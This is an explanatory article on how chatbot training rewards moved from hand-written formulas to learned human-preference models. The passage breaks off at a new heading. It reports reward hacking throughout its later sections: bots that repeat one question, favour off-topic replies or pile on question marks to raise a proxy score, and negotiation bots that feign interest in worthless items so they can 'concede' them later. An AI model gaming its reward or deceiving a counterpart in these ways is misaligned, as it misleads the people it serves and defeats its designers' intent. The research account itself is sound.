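# From hand-written dialogue rewards to learned human-preference reward models

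## How a chatbot is trained by reward

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early chatbots followed scripts. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly built them from neural networks, which learn conversational patterns from examples. Training often has two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict what people said next in a large collection of recorded conversations. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the network writes its own replies, each reply receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the network to produce high-reward replies more often. The network being trained is called the *policy*, which in mathematical terms is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

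Around 2016, researchers computed the reward with formulas they wrote themselves, which measured things like how closely a reply repeated the same speaker's previous line. By 2022, the reward for the best-known chatbots came from a second neural network, which had learned from human judgments which of several replies people prefer.

### Predicting the next line

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, described one of the first chatbots of the new kind. They trained one version on chats from a computer help desk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each subtitle as the reply to the one before. The network works through a reply one word at a time. Its probability for a whole reply *y* to a message *x* is the product of the probabilities of the words:

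p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training raises this product for the replies that people gave. To answer a new message, the program then searches for a reply with a high probability. The simplest method is to take the most likely word at each step.

This worked better than one might expect. The help-desk version could walk a user through a failed network connection. But Vinyals and Le wrote in their abstract that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information, usually over many turns, while next-word training only concerns the next line.

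The most visible symptom was the *dull reply*, an answer such as "I don't know" that fits almost any message and ends the exchange. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the ranked replies from a network trained on 20 million pairs of subtitles. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. In natural logarithms, these correspond to typical word probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.19. *Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li's lecture slides on this line of work, reports that such replies made up 30% of the model's output. Banning specific phrases doesn't help much, according to the slides, because a model blocked from saying "I don't know" can still say "I have no idea", "I don't have a clue" or many other variants.

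The network often replies "I don't know" partly because the phrase is common in the training data. It appeared in 0.45% of the sentences, which is a lot for one phrase in such a varied collection. The phrase also fits nearly everywhere, while good answers vary widely. Suppose you ask a hundred people "How old are you?" and six reply "I don't know". The other ninety-four give their ages, but no age comes up more than four times. "I don't know" is then the most likely reply. A network could learn these proportions perfectly and still give dull replies, because the program selects the most likely one.

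Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the scattering explanation on machine translation, where a sentence has roughly one correct meaning and networks of the same design do not produce bland output. They shuffled part of their English–German training data, pairing English sentences with random German ones. With three quarters of the data shuffled, the output shrank from 99% to 93% of the length of the human translations. With all of it shuffled, the figure was 74%, and the output used a far narrower range of words. The figure for their dialogue model was 81%. Scattered answers therefore do produce short, bland output, but the effect is modest until the shuffling is nearly total, and total shuffling is an unusual case because the input then carries no information about the output.

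Dull replies were not an inevitable result of next-word training, either. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed three proposed causes and added a fourth, over-confidence, in which the network puts too much probability on its top-ranked word and the error grows through the sentence. They suggested standard settings that spread the probability out. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, searched over settings of that sort. Their untuned model scored "I don't know" above the real reply on 71.5% of the prompts it had trained on, and tuning brought this below 5%. But human raters' average score for interestingness rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for replies written by people.

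Making networks bigger helped more than rewards did. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 2.6 billion adjustable numbers on 40 billion words of social media conversation, only to predict the next piece of text. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The network averaged 72% across the two measures, and people averaged 86%. Bigger networks and more data could therefore provide a good part of what researchers in 2016 had hoped to get from rewards. Nobody had a network like that in 2016, and rewards looked like the way to get better replies.

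### Making good replies likelier

Reinforcement learning drops the recorded reply. The policy writes something, the reward comes back as a number, and the update depends on whether that number beats the average. The usual method, *policy gradient*, fits on one line:

θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the reply, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives that reply. θ is the set of all adjustable numbers in the network, *r* is the reward, *b* is a baseline (an estimate of the average reward), and α sets the step size. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move θ to make this reply more likely. θ moves in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) used an update of this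 form in one stage of training, with an additional network to estimate the baseline.

In this example, a policy can give only three replies to "How old are you?" θ holds one adjustable score for each reply, and the standard softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The numbers are for illustration. The average reward at the start is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. The last column shows the effect of one step with α = 1, averaged over the replies that the policy would write.

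| Reply | Probability before | Reward | Reward minus average | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.600 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.545 |
| "I'm 16." | 0.300 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.341 |
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 0.100 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.114 |

The average reward has now risen to 0.28. Once it passes 0.5, the update starts to make "I'm 16" less likely as well. Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021), in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, summarise the method as making better responses more likely and poor ones less likely, which is right if "better" means better than the policy's own average.

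The best reply in this example gains probability slowly because the policy seldom writes it. If the policy never wrote that reply, its high reward would have no effect. The second stage therefore needs the first. A network with random settings would produce gibberish and might never write a reply that scored well, so Li and colleagues started from a network that already gave plausible replies.

The reward enters the formula only as a number, so training works the same way whether that number is a word count, a person's mark out of ten or the output of another network.

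### Two copies talking

The chatbot needed a conversation partner, and people are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues used *self-play*, in which two copies of the chatbot talked to each other. The program gave the first copy an opening message from the film subtitles, then passed each reply to the other copy. The researchers began with conversations of two turns and lengthened them to at most five. These conversations required only computing time, and the subtitles supplied 800,000 suitable openings.

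Self-play also let the researchers score a reply by what happened after it. In one simulated conversation from before this training, one copy of the chatbot says it is 16, the other asks "16?", and the first replies that it doesn't know what the other is talking about. The two then repeat nearly the same pair of lines until the simulation stops. The reply that started this loop is only a bit dull on its own. The harm appears in the turns that follow, which next-word training doesn't take into account. With self-play, the researchers could add up the rewards over the whole exchange and adjust each reply according to the total.

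The simulations had to be short because five candidate replies at each of five turns already give 3,125 possible conversations. Both speakers were also copies of the same program, so a conversation they could keep going wasn't necessarily one that a person would want to be in.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Nobody can directly compute how good a conversation is, so the reward has to be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse.

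*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of such failures, gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its designer notices that it uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and therefore rewards it for using bleach. The robot can now earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a good measure of cleaning while the robot was trying to clean, but not once it was trying to use bleach. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a reliable measure tends to fail when it becomes a target.

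A crude proxy can still be safe if it ranks courses of action in the right order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formalizes this idea and illustrates it with another cleaning robot. Suppose cleaning the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the robot's reward counts rooms. The robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (two rooms, true value 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (one room, true value 3), so it will clean those instead. This reward is hackable because it ranks the two options in the opposite order to their true values. If the kitchen were worth 2, counting rooms would never reverse the true order, and the proxy would be harmless.

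Proxies based on human judgment can fail in the same way. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. If the reward had been based only on whether a reply made sense, these dull replies would have earned a high reward. When raters also judged whether replies were specific, the program scored zero on that measure.

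### Three places to get a reward

The easiest way to produce rewards is for a developer to write a formula. Patlan and colleagues mention form-filling systems that lose reward for every extra question they ask, and conversational systems that gain reward for longer exchanges with some substance. A formula scores a reply instantly and anyone can read it, but it covers only what its author thought of. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own formulas and said that rewards would ideally come from people.

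A person's judgment is closer to the goal than a hand-written reward. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), includes a question-answering bot that learned from paid workers online, through numerical rewards and written comments. But it is hard to collect enough human scores, because policy gradient needs a new score for every reply the policy tries, and people get tired, disagree and have to be paid.

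The remaining source of reward is a model that learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict how a person would rate a reply, and then scores as many replies as training requires. Like other proxies, this model can be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward may give absurdly high values to some unusual input, which a policy could find. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argued that learning rewards from human feedback helps avoid the most obvious errors but still leaves room for reward hacking.

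The change from the first source to the other two took only a few years:

- **2016:** Li and colleagues train a chatbot in self-play on formulas.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and use it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs.
- **2020:** OpenAI applies the method to written summaries. Pushed too far, it produces text that the reward model scores highly and human raters dislike.
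- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, whose training includes rewards from a model of human preferences.
- **2025–2026:** Developers make growing use of written criteria, which a language model checks a reply against. A general textbook, Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers preference rewards alongside rewards from programs that verify an answer.

This history raises the questions of why human judgments, and models of those judgments, replaced the formulas so quickly, and how much of the trouble with formulas the change solved.

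## The hand-written reward of 2016

Reinforcement learning had long been used in dialogue systems that carried out tasks, such as handling email by voice. Those systems often chose from a small set of actions, and developers designed a new reward for each task. Casual conversation has no task to complete, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, describes the lack of a clear measure of success as a main obstacle to training chatbots by reward. The survey describes the 2016 paper by Li and colleagues as the first attempt to train a complete reply-writing network this way. Jianfeng Gao and Michel Galley worked on both the survey and the 2016 paper.

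Li and colleagues started from the idea that a good turn in a conversation gives the other speaker something to respond to, adds something new and fits what came before. They wrote a formula for each of these qualities and used a weighted sum of the three as the reward.

### The three formulas

*Ease of answering* is about how easily the other speaker can reply. "I'm 16" answers a question about age but leaves the other speaker to find a new subject, while "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" gives them something to respond to. Li and colleagues pointed out that improvising comedians often follow a similar rule, "Yes, and…".

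No program can directly measure how easy a turn is to answer, so Li and colleagues measured how likely a dull reply is to follow it. They listed eight dull replies that networks of this kind produce very often, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The score for a turn *a* is

r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ (1/N_d) × log p(d | a)

The sum runs over the eight dull replies *d*. N_d is the number of words in *d*, and p(d | a) is the probability that *d* follows *a*. If the words in the dull replies have a typical probability of 0.14, r₁ is about 2. If the typical probability is 0.05, r₁ is about 3, which is better.

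These probabilities come from the network as it was after next-line training, not from the policy, which keeps changing as it trains. If the policy supplied them, it could raise its own score by never writing the eight phrases, even if its turns were hard to answer.

The eight phrases cover only a few of the many ways to say "I don't know". Li and colleagues expected the list to work for similar phrases too, because the network represents similar sentences in similar ways. For example, a turn that seldom leads to "I have no idea" should also seldom lead to "I don't have a clue".

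*Information flow* is a penalty on speakers who repeat themselves:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are vectors, lists of numbers the network uses to represent two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A speaker who says the same thing twice gets a cosine of 1 and an r₂ of 0. With a cosine of 0.5, r₂ is 0.69. Li and colleagues wanted to prevent conversations like one in which two copies of an earlier chatbot kept saying "See you later" to each other.

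A chatbot could do well on both of these scores with a stream of remarks on unrelated subjects, or even with ungrammatical ones. Li and colleagues therefore added *coherence*:

r₃ = (1/N_a) × log p(a | s) + (1/N_m) × log p_back(m | a)

In this formula, *s* stands for the last two turns, *m* for the message that *a* answers, and N_a and N_m for the numbers of words in *a* and *m*. The forward part measures how natural the reply is after those two turns. The backward part measures how easily the message could be guessed from the reply. Li and colleagues computed it with another network, trained on the same kind of data with messages and replies swapped. "I don't know" scores well on the forward part but badly on the backward part, because it could follow almost any message.

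The backward part comes from a method that Li and colleagues had introduced in 2015, which uses *mutual information*, a measure of how strongly a message and a reply depend on each other. They scored a reply by its probability after the message, minus a penalty for being common in general:

log p(a | m) − λ log p(a)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. By Bayes' theorem, log p(a) equals log p(a | m) + log p(m) − log p(m | a). Substitute that, drop log p(m) because it is the same for every candidate reply, and the score becomes

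(1 − λ) log p(a | m) + λ log p(m | a)

So rewarding a high backward probability amounts to penalising replies that are common in any context. When λ is one half, the two parts have equal weight, as in r₃, but r₃ also divides each part by a word count.

The full reward is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Li and colleagues gave no reason for these weights. They reported no runs with one of the formulas left out, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. The total is often negative because r₃ is a sum of log probabilities, but this doesn't harm training, which depends only on whether a reply scores above or below the average.

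### How an off-topic reply can win

The replies and values in this example are invented. Suppose the chatbot has said "I work at the hospital" and the other speaker asks "Do you like it there?"

| Reply | r₁ | Cosine | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I like working at the hospital." | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −3.5 | −1.22 |
| B: "Mostly, but the nights are long. Where do you work?" | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −4.2 | −1.18 |
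| C: "My brother bought a boat. Can you swim?" | 3.5 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −5.5 | −1.13 |

C gets the highest reward, although most people would choose B. After weighting, C scores 1.00 lower than A on coherence, but 0.38 higher on ease of answering and 0.72 higher on information flow, which puts it just ahead. Without information flow, A would come first and C would come last by a wide margin.

Because r₂ is minus the logarithm of the cosine, it grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. If the cosine for C fell from 0.05 to 0.005, r₂ would rise by another 2.3, although no reader would find the reply any fresher. The logarithm is undefined when the cosine is zero or negative, and Li and colleagues did not describe how their program handled such cases.

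The coherence reward offers some protection. It can fall without limit, so gibberish, whose words have tiny probabilities, should still get a low total reward. A fluent change of subject is harder to penalize, because most of its words are quite likely given the words before them. How often such replies got the highest reward depends on how close to zero the cosine came for real sentences, which Li and colleagues didn't report.

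*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* gives a different version of information flow. It passes the cosine through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), before taking the logarithm, which keeps r₂ between 0.31 and 1.31. The totals in the example are now −1.16 for A, −1.23 for B and −1.71 for C. The off-topic reply, C, now comes last, as it should, but A wins even though it mostly repeats the chatbot's previous line. After weighting, information flow can change the total by at most 0.25, which is too little to overcome A's lead on coherence, so B loses under this version as well. A more recent reward for clarifying questions, in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), caps the credit for new information so that a single very productive question can't dominate.

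Changing the weights could fix this example but might put another set of replies in the wrong order. Li and colleagues could judge their choice of weights only by reading what the chatbot wrote or asking people.

### From subtitles to self-play

Training began with about 80 million examples from film subtitles. The network learned to predict each line from the two before it. The subtitle files don't record who is speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a full turn. Li and colleagues had acknowledged in 2015 that two consecutive lines may belong to the same character, or even to different scenes. Some of the replies the network learned from were therefore the same person continuing to speak. This noise also affected the reward, because networks trained on subtitles supplied the probabilities in r₁ and r₃.

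The next stage prepared a better starting policy for self-play, because the plain network would have filled the simulated conversations with dull replies. In 2015, Li and colleagues had used mutual information only after training, to reorder a long list of the plain network's candidate replies. Now they trained the network with mutual information as the reward. *Teaching Machines to Converse* describes how they phased the reward in. At first, ordinary next-word training covered the opening words of each reply, and the reward affected only the rest. They then gradually reduced the number of words trained the ordinary way to zero.

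The last stage of training was self-play. Li and colleagues chose the opening messages from 10 million subtitle lines, keeping those least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". They wanted to avoid openings like "why?", which give the other speaker little to respond to. This was sensible for training, but it meant that the chatbot practised on unusually easy openings, while people do sometimes begin a conversation with "why?"

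At each turn, the program drew five candidate replies from the policy. It added random noise when doing so, because the candidates otherwise differed in little more than punctuation. Each candidate then received its own reward plus a share of what followed:

R(a) = r(a) + 0.99 × (the expected R of the other copy's next reply)

The factor 0.99 slightly reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward four turns later still counts for 96% of its value.

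The policy generated each reply from only the last two turns. Training took into account a reply's consequences up to five turns ahead, but the policy could not detect when it was repeating a question from before those two turns.

### Longer conversations, similar replies

Li and colleagues compared three chatbots: the plain network, the mutual-information model and the policy after self-play.

| Chatbot | Average simulated turns | Distinct words per 1,000 words | Distinct word pairs per 1,000 words | BLEU |
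|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.68 | 6.2 | 15 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 11 | 31 | 1.44 |
| After self-play | 4.48 | 17 | 41 | 1.28 |

The self-play chatbot used a wider range of words and kept conversations going about one turn longer than the mutual-information model. But the difference in length depends heavily on how Li and colleagues defined the end of a conversation. They gave each chatbot 1,000 opening messages and let two copies of it talk to each other. A conversation ended when a speaker used one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. If neither happened, the program stopped the conversation before the eighth turn.

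These are nearly the same faults that the reward penalises. The ease-of-answering term lowers the reward for turns that invite a listed dull reply, and the information-flow term lowers it for speakers who repeat themselves. The rise from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is good evidence that the training worked as designed, but weak evidence that the conversations got better, because a conversation could avoid both faults and still be poor.

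BLEU, a standard measure from machine translation, compares the wording of a reply with what the character in the film said. The score fell from 1.44 for the mutual-information model to 1.28 after self-play. Li and colleagues gave these figures in a footnote and argued that matching the original line was not the goal. That seems fair, since a good reply may have no words in common with the script. All three chatbots also scored close to 0 on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100.

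The human judgments are more informative. Li and colleagues paid online workers to compare the output of the self-play chatbot with that of the mutual-information model. Three judges saw each item and could call a tie. *Teaching Machines to Converse* gives the outcomes as percentages:

| What the judges compared | Items | Self-play won | Self-play lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
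| Ease of answering a single reply | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a whole simulated conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The 2016 paper instead gives average differences in score, of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.17. These are in the same order as the percentages but not in the same proportions. The lead of 60 percentage points for whole conversations is about twice the lead of 29 points for ease of answering, while 0.17 is only about 1.4 times 0.12. Perhaps the percentages count the majority verdict on each item and the averages count every judge's vote. Li and colleagues did not explain the difference, so it is safer to rely on the direction of these results than on their size.

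For single replies, the 2016 paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.05, which includes zero difference. Li and colleagues had expected this, since they had trained the chatbot to do well over a whole conversation rather than in the next reply. Still, it means that a person who saw only one message and one reply would hardly have noticed an improvement.

The result for ease of answering supports the formula. Judges who saw only the text tended to agree that the self-play chatbot's replies were easier to respond to, so the probability of eight dull phrases did track something people recognise. This is a little less convincing because the instructions promised a bonus to judges whose answers were consistent with one another. That may have encouraged them to look for an obvious cue, such as a question mark, that other judges would also use.

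The lead was biggest for whole conversations, but the judges were reading transcripts of the chatbot talking to itself. The comparison was also fairly easy to win. The mutual-information model's conversations lasted 3.40 turns on average before a dull phrase or a repetition, so many of its five-turn transcripts had probably broken down before the end. The judges may often have been comparing these with conversations that hadn't broken down yet. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, later had people chat live with their bots, and argued that this was a more realistic test than running a model in the setting where it had trained.

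The sample conversations suggest that self-play delayed the collapse without preventing it. In one, a speaker asks "Where are you going?" and the other says they are going to the police station. The first offers to come along, the other refuses, and they argue for a few turns. This is much livelier than the mutual-information model's version, which gets stuck on "See you later" by the third turn. But then one speaker says "I don't know what you are talking about", and the other answers "You don't know what you are saying". The self-play version of the conversation about being 16 ends with the same two lines.

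### Loops, drift and questions

Li and colleagues checked the output for errors and found that the chatbot could still get stuck in a loop if the loop was long enough. In their example, one speaker asks the other's name and age and is told "Daniel" and "Twelve". The other speaker then asks the same questions and gets the same answers, and the questions start again.

Nothing in the reward prevents this loop. Information flow compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, and in this loop those two turns always differ. Each answer fits its question, so coherence should be high too, and neither speaker uses a dull phrase. The rule for ending test conversations has the same gap, so the Daniel loop would run until the program cut it off and would count as one of the longest conversations in the test. Li and colleagues blamed the loop on the short history that the model considers.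 A longer history would presumably catch this loop, but the chatbot might then find a longer one.

They also saw the chatbot drift to less relevant topics, which they attributed to a trade-off in the reward between staying relevant and avoiding repetition. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* likewise says that ease of answering and information flow favour conversations that change subject too often for people to follow, and that coherence is included mainly to counteract this. Coherence had twice the weight of each of the others, but that was evidently not enough to stop the drift.

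The chatbot also tended to end its turns with a question. Li and colleagues presented this as a success, because a question invites the other speaker to continue. In a random sample of eight replies, three from the self-play chatbot were bare questions, compared with one from the mutual-information model. Some of these work well, such as "About what?" in reply to "We'd have to talk to him", which is what a person might say. But when someone asked for its full name, the chatbot replied "What's yours?" without answering. That reply is easier to respond to than the mutual-information model's "I have no idea", but no more informative.

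It isn't obvious why the formulas favoured questions, since none of them has a term for questions. Ease of answering might have discouraged them, because the plain network's top answer to "How old are you?" was "I don't know". One possible explanation is that a question gets a share of the next turn's reward. An answer usually depends closely on the question before it, so it scores well on coherence. Li and colleagues didn't test this. The 2016 system's habit of asking questions was mild compared with what could happen once researchers rewarded questions directly, as Saleh and colleagues did in 2019.

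Li and colleagues wrote that the "fundamental problem" was that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". Their formulas were easy to compute and captured some of what makes a conversation good, but they wrote that the system would ideally receive its rewards from people. They also noted that they could explore only a few candidates over a few turns, a more practical limit that a different reward would not have removed.

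Researchers now tend to see the work as part of an earlier period. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a different Li on judging whole conversations, mentions it as an example of handcrafted rewards for small models. Jiwei Li had moved on much sooner. Because human rewards are costly, Li's next step in *Teaching Machines to Converse* was to train a second network to supply the reward in place of the human evaluator.

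## How bots exploited hand-written rewards, and what restrained them

The chatbot that Li and colleagues trained in 2016 got stuck in long loops, drifted off topic and tended to end its turns with a question. Researchers who later rewarded questions, laughter or long conversations directly got much stranger results. Three faults can produce such results. The reward formula can omit something that matters, so a chatbot can satisfy it completely and still converse badly. The chatbot can learn to exploit a loophole, scoring well in a way the formula's author didn't anticipate. It can also practise with a simulated partner that doesn't react as a person would, and so learn the wrong habits even with a good formula. Identifying the fault matters because rewriting the formula doesn't fix an unrealistic partner.

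### How many questions people want

If a designer rewards every reply that contains a question, the formula doesn't account for any limit on how many questions a person wants to hear. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues looked for that limit without training on a reward. They sorted human replies into groups with different shares of questions, tagged each group with its share, and trained a network to write replies that matched the tag. They could then set how often the chatbot asked questions, from almost never to nearly every turn. They had similar controls for repetition, rare words and how closely a reply related to the other speaker's message. Over 100 paid raters tried each of 28 versions, chatting for six turns and then answering questions about the conversation.

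Raters found the chatbot most engaging when 65.7% of its turns contained a question, and less engaging when it asked more often. In the human conversations it had learned from, the share was 28.8%. A reward that counts questions would rank a version that asked on 99.5% of its turns above the one people enjoyed most. The 99.5% version asked too many questions, but they were ordinary and well-formed, so it wasn't exploiting a loophole.

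Even this limit depends on what the raters are judging. They rated a version that asked questions on 48.9% of its turns the best listener. Only 11.9% of those who talked to the version that asked questions on 99.5% of its turns said it asked too many, so complaints alone would hardly have revealed the problem. See and colleagues warned that this tolerance may be specific to their task, in which two strangers with invented personalities get to know each other. Constant questions would probably be more annoying in ordinary life.

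Two sensible rules can also interfere with each other. When See and colleagues combined the highest question setting with a penalty for repeating pairs of words, the share of turns with questions dropped to about 80%. Many questions begin with "do you" or "what is", and the penalty discouraged the chatbot from using these openings twice. They had to relax the penalty to reach 99.5%.

They also tried a cruder method that leaves the network unchanged. As the program picks each word, it adds a bonus for words on a list, in this case question words and the question mark. With a large bonus, the output included strings such as "What???????" and "Who? When? How?". A bonus for words related to the other speaker's message failed in a similar way. When someone asked whether the chatbot often went for coffee, a modest bonus gave "I do, usually at starbucks", but a large one gave "Not often, usually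 with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." These outputs exploit loopholes, earning a high bonus with little of what the designers wanted. The first method seldom produced them, because the network had learned each setting from replies that people wrote.

### One formula, two learners

Saleh and colleagues trained bots with a question reward for any reply that contained both a question word and a question mark. They compared two learners that started as the same network and practised by talking to a frozen copy of it, with three turns per side. One used ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each word. The other also adjusted the probabilities of a vector that the network draws at random before each reply as a rough plan for the sentence.

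The word-level learner soon settled on a single question and repeated it. This earned more question reward than the other learner got, so it was the better chatbot by the formula, but people who chatted with the bots live rated it much lower. Saleh and colleagues tested ten bots, one for each combination of two learners and five rewards, and added up each bot's ratings for quality, fluency, diversity and relevance. The bot that repeated one question had the lowest total, 9.80, and the other learner's question bot had the highest, 14.14. (The four printed ratings add up to 11.23 and 15.48, but these two bots still come last and first.) The two bots differed most in diversity, scoring 2.45 and 4.47 on a seven-point scale.

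The same reward thus produced both the worst bot and the best one. Nobody could have predicted this from the formula alone, because whether a loophole gets exploited also depends on the learner. Saleh and colleagues did not explain why the second learner failed to exploit it. Perhaps adjusting the plan makes questions in general more likely, while adjusting individual words can quickly teach the bot to repeat one exact sentence. If so, the second learner might have learned to do the same with longer training.

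People also had their longest chats with the worst bot, with an average length of 12.98 compared with 11.68 for the best bot. Researchers often treat chat length as a sign of engagement, and some have used it as a reward, but ranking these bots by chat length would have put the worst one first.

The reward for similarity failed less obviously. It measured how close a reply was in meaning to the other speaker's message, as a stand-in for relevance. The second learner raised this score more than the first did, yet people gave its replies the lowest relevance rating of all ten bots, 2.22. See and colleagues likewise found that none of their settings for relatedness did better than not controlling it. A relevant reply often doesn't resemble the message much. If someone mentions a death in the family, "I'm so sorry" is a better answer than another remark about death.

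One defence is to combine several rewards, so that a trick that raises one lowers another. Saleh and colleagues trained on a mixture of all five: questions, similarity, positive sentiment, less repetition and less offensive language. Repeating one question now lowered the reward for avoiding repetition. In a separate set of ratings, the word-level learner scored 13.84, the second learner 14.49, and the network they both started from 14.27. The mixture prevented the collapse, but the second learner improved on the starting network by only 0.22 on a scale from 4 to 28. Rewards worked better for narrow aims. Training against offensive language alone cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5% to less than 0.5%.

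### A partner who gives in

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a much less disputable reward. Two speakers had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value to each speaker, and neither could see the other's values. A speaker's reward was the total value of the items they got, up to a maximum of 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then trained for a higher score by negotiating with a copy of itself.

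When Lewis and colleagues let both copies of their negotiation chatbot learn, the copies' language moved away from human language. The researchers therefore froze one copy, and after every four reward-based updates to the other, they made one update that trained it to imitate the human negotiations. This kept the chatbot intelligible. But the frozen partner compromised too easily and could never learn not to, so the chatbot often just rephrased the same demand every turn.

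| Opponent | Score before reward training | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated partner | 5.4 | 7.1 | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| People | 4.7 | 4.3 | 76.5% | 67.3% |

People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to such a stubborn opponent. The trained chatbot earned slightly more than before from each deal it made with people, 6.4 points instead of 6.2, but it made fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues also had the chatbot plan ahead by simulating the rest of the negotiation before choosing each message. With both planning and reward training, it scored 8.3 against the simulated partner and 4.6 against people, who agreed to a deal only 57.2% of the time, compared with 80.1% when two people negotiated with each other.

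The points accurately measured success at the task, so most of this failure came from the partner. But the reward left out honesty, and the chatbots sometimes used a tactic nobody had programmed, pretending to want an item that was worthless to them so they could "concede" it later.

The loss of human language that Lewis and colleagues saw when both copies learned is called *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in chatbots that train only to complete a task. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found a way to measure it, using two programs that had already learned to translate. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first program's reward depended only on how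 likely the second was to produce the correct German. The researchers used BLEU to score both translations against human versions.

After joint training, the German score had risen from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English had fallen from 27.18 to 12.38. Some messages became lists of repeated words, such as "table table table". In one run, the first program used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had written "child". The second program correctly turned "punk" into the German for "child", so the reward didn't reflect the error, although a person reading the English would have been misled. Most of the improvement was possible without this drift. When Lee and colleagues trained only the second program and left the English alone, the German score still reached 22.37.

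They then added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. The English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training data. But probable English can still have the wrong meaning. A message about an old man in a black jacket came out in nearly correct English, but without the word "black". The best results came from also rewarding English that matched a photograph of the scene, which raised the score to as high as 26.24, close to where it started.

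Other researchers limited what the reward could change. Lu and colleagues repeatedly copied the chatbot, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) went further and used the reward only to choose among sentences proposed by an already trained language model. This worked best with human partners. But the reward can't improve the proposals, so the method does poorly when the model seldom proposes a suitable sentence.

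*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) froze the part of the chatbot that writes sentences, so the reward could not change the wording of a given type of reply. It trained only the part that chooses the type of turn, such as a question about the current topic or a statement that changes the subject. The reward gave two thirds of its weight to the expected length of the conversation and one third to relevance. The share of simulated conversations with at least one change of subject rose from 65.4% before training to 94.4% after. In conversations with people, it was only 48.1% after training. The trained chatbot's conversations averaged 7.87 turns with a copy of itself and 5.58 with people.

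Raters judged 34.1% of the chatbot's replies irrelevant, meaningless or ungrammatical after the reward training, up from 27.9% before it. The share they found informative and interesting also rose, from 24.4% to 27.3%. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that training had encouraged the chatbot to change the subject, which made its replies somewhat less relevant. Freezing the sentence writer protected the language, but the chatbot could still increase its reward through its choice of subject.

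### Scoring what people do next

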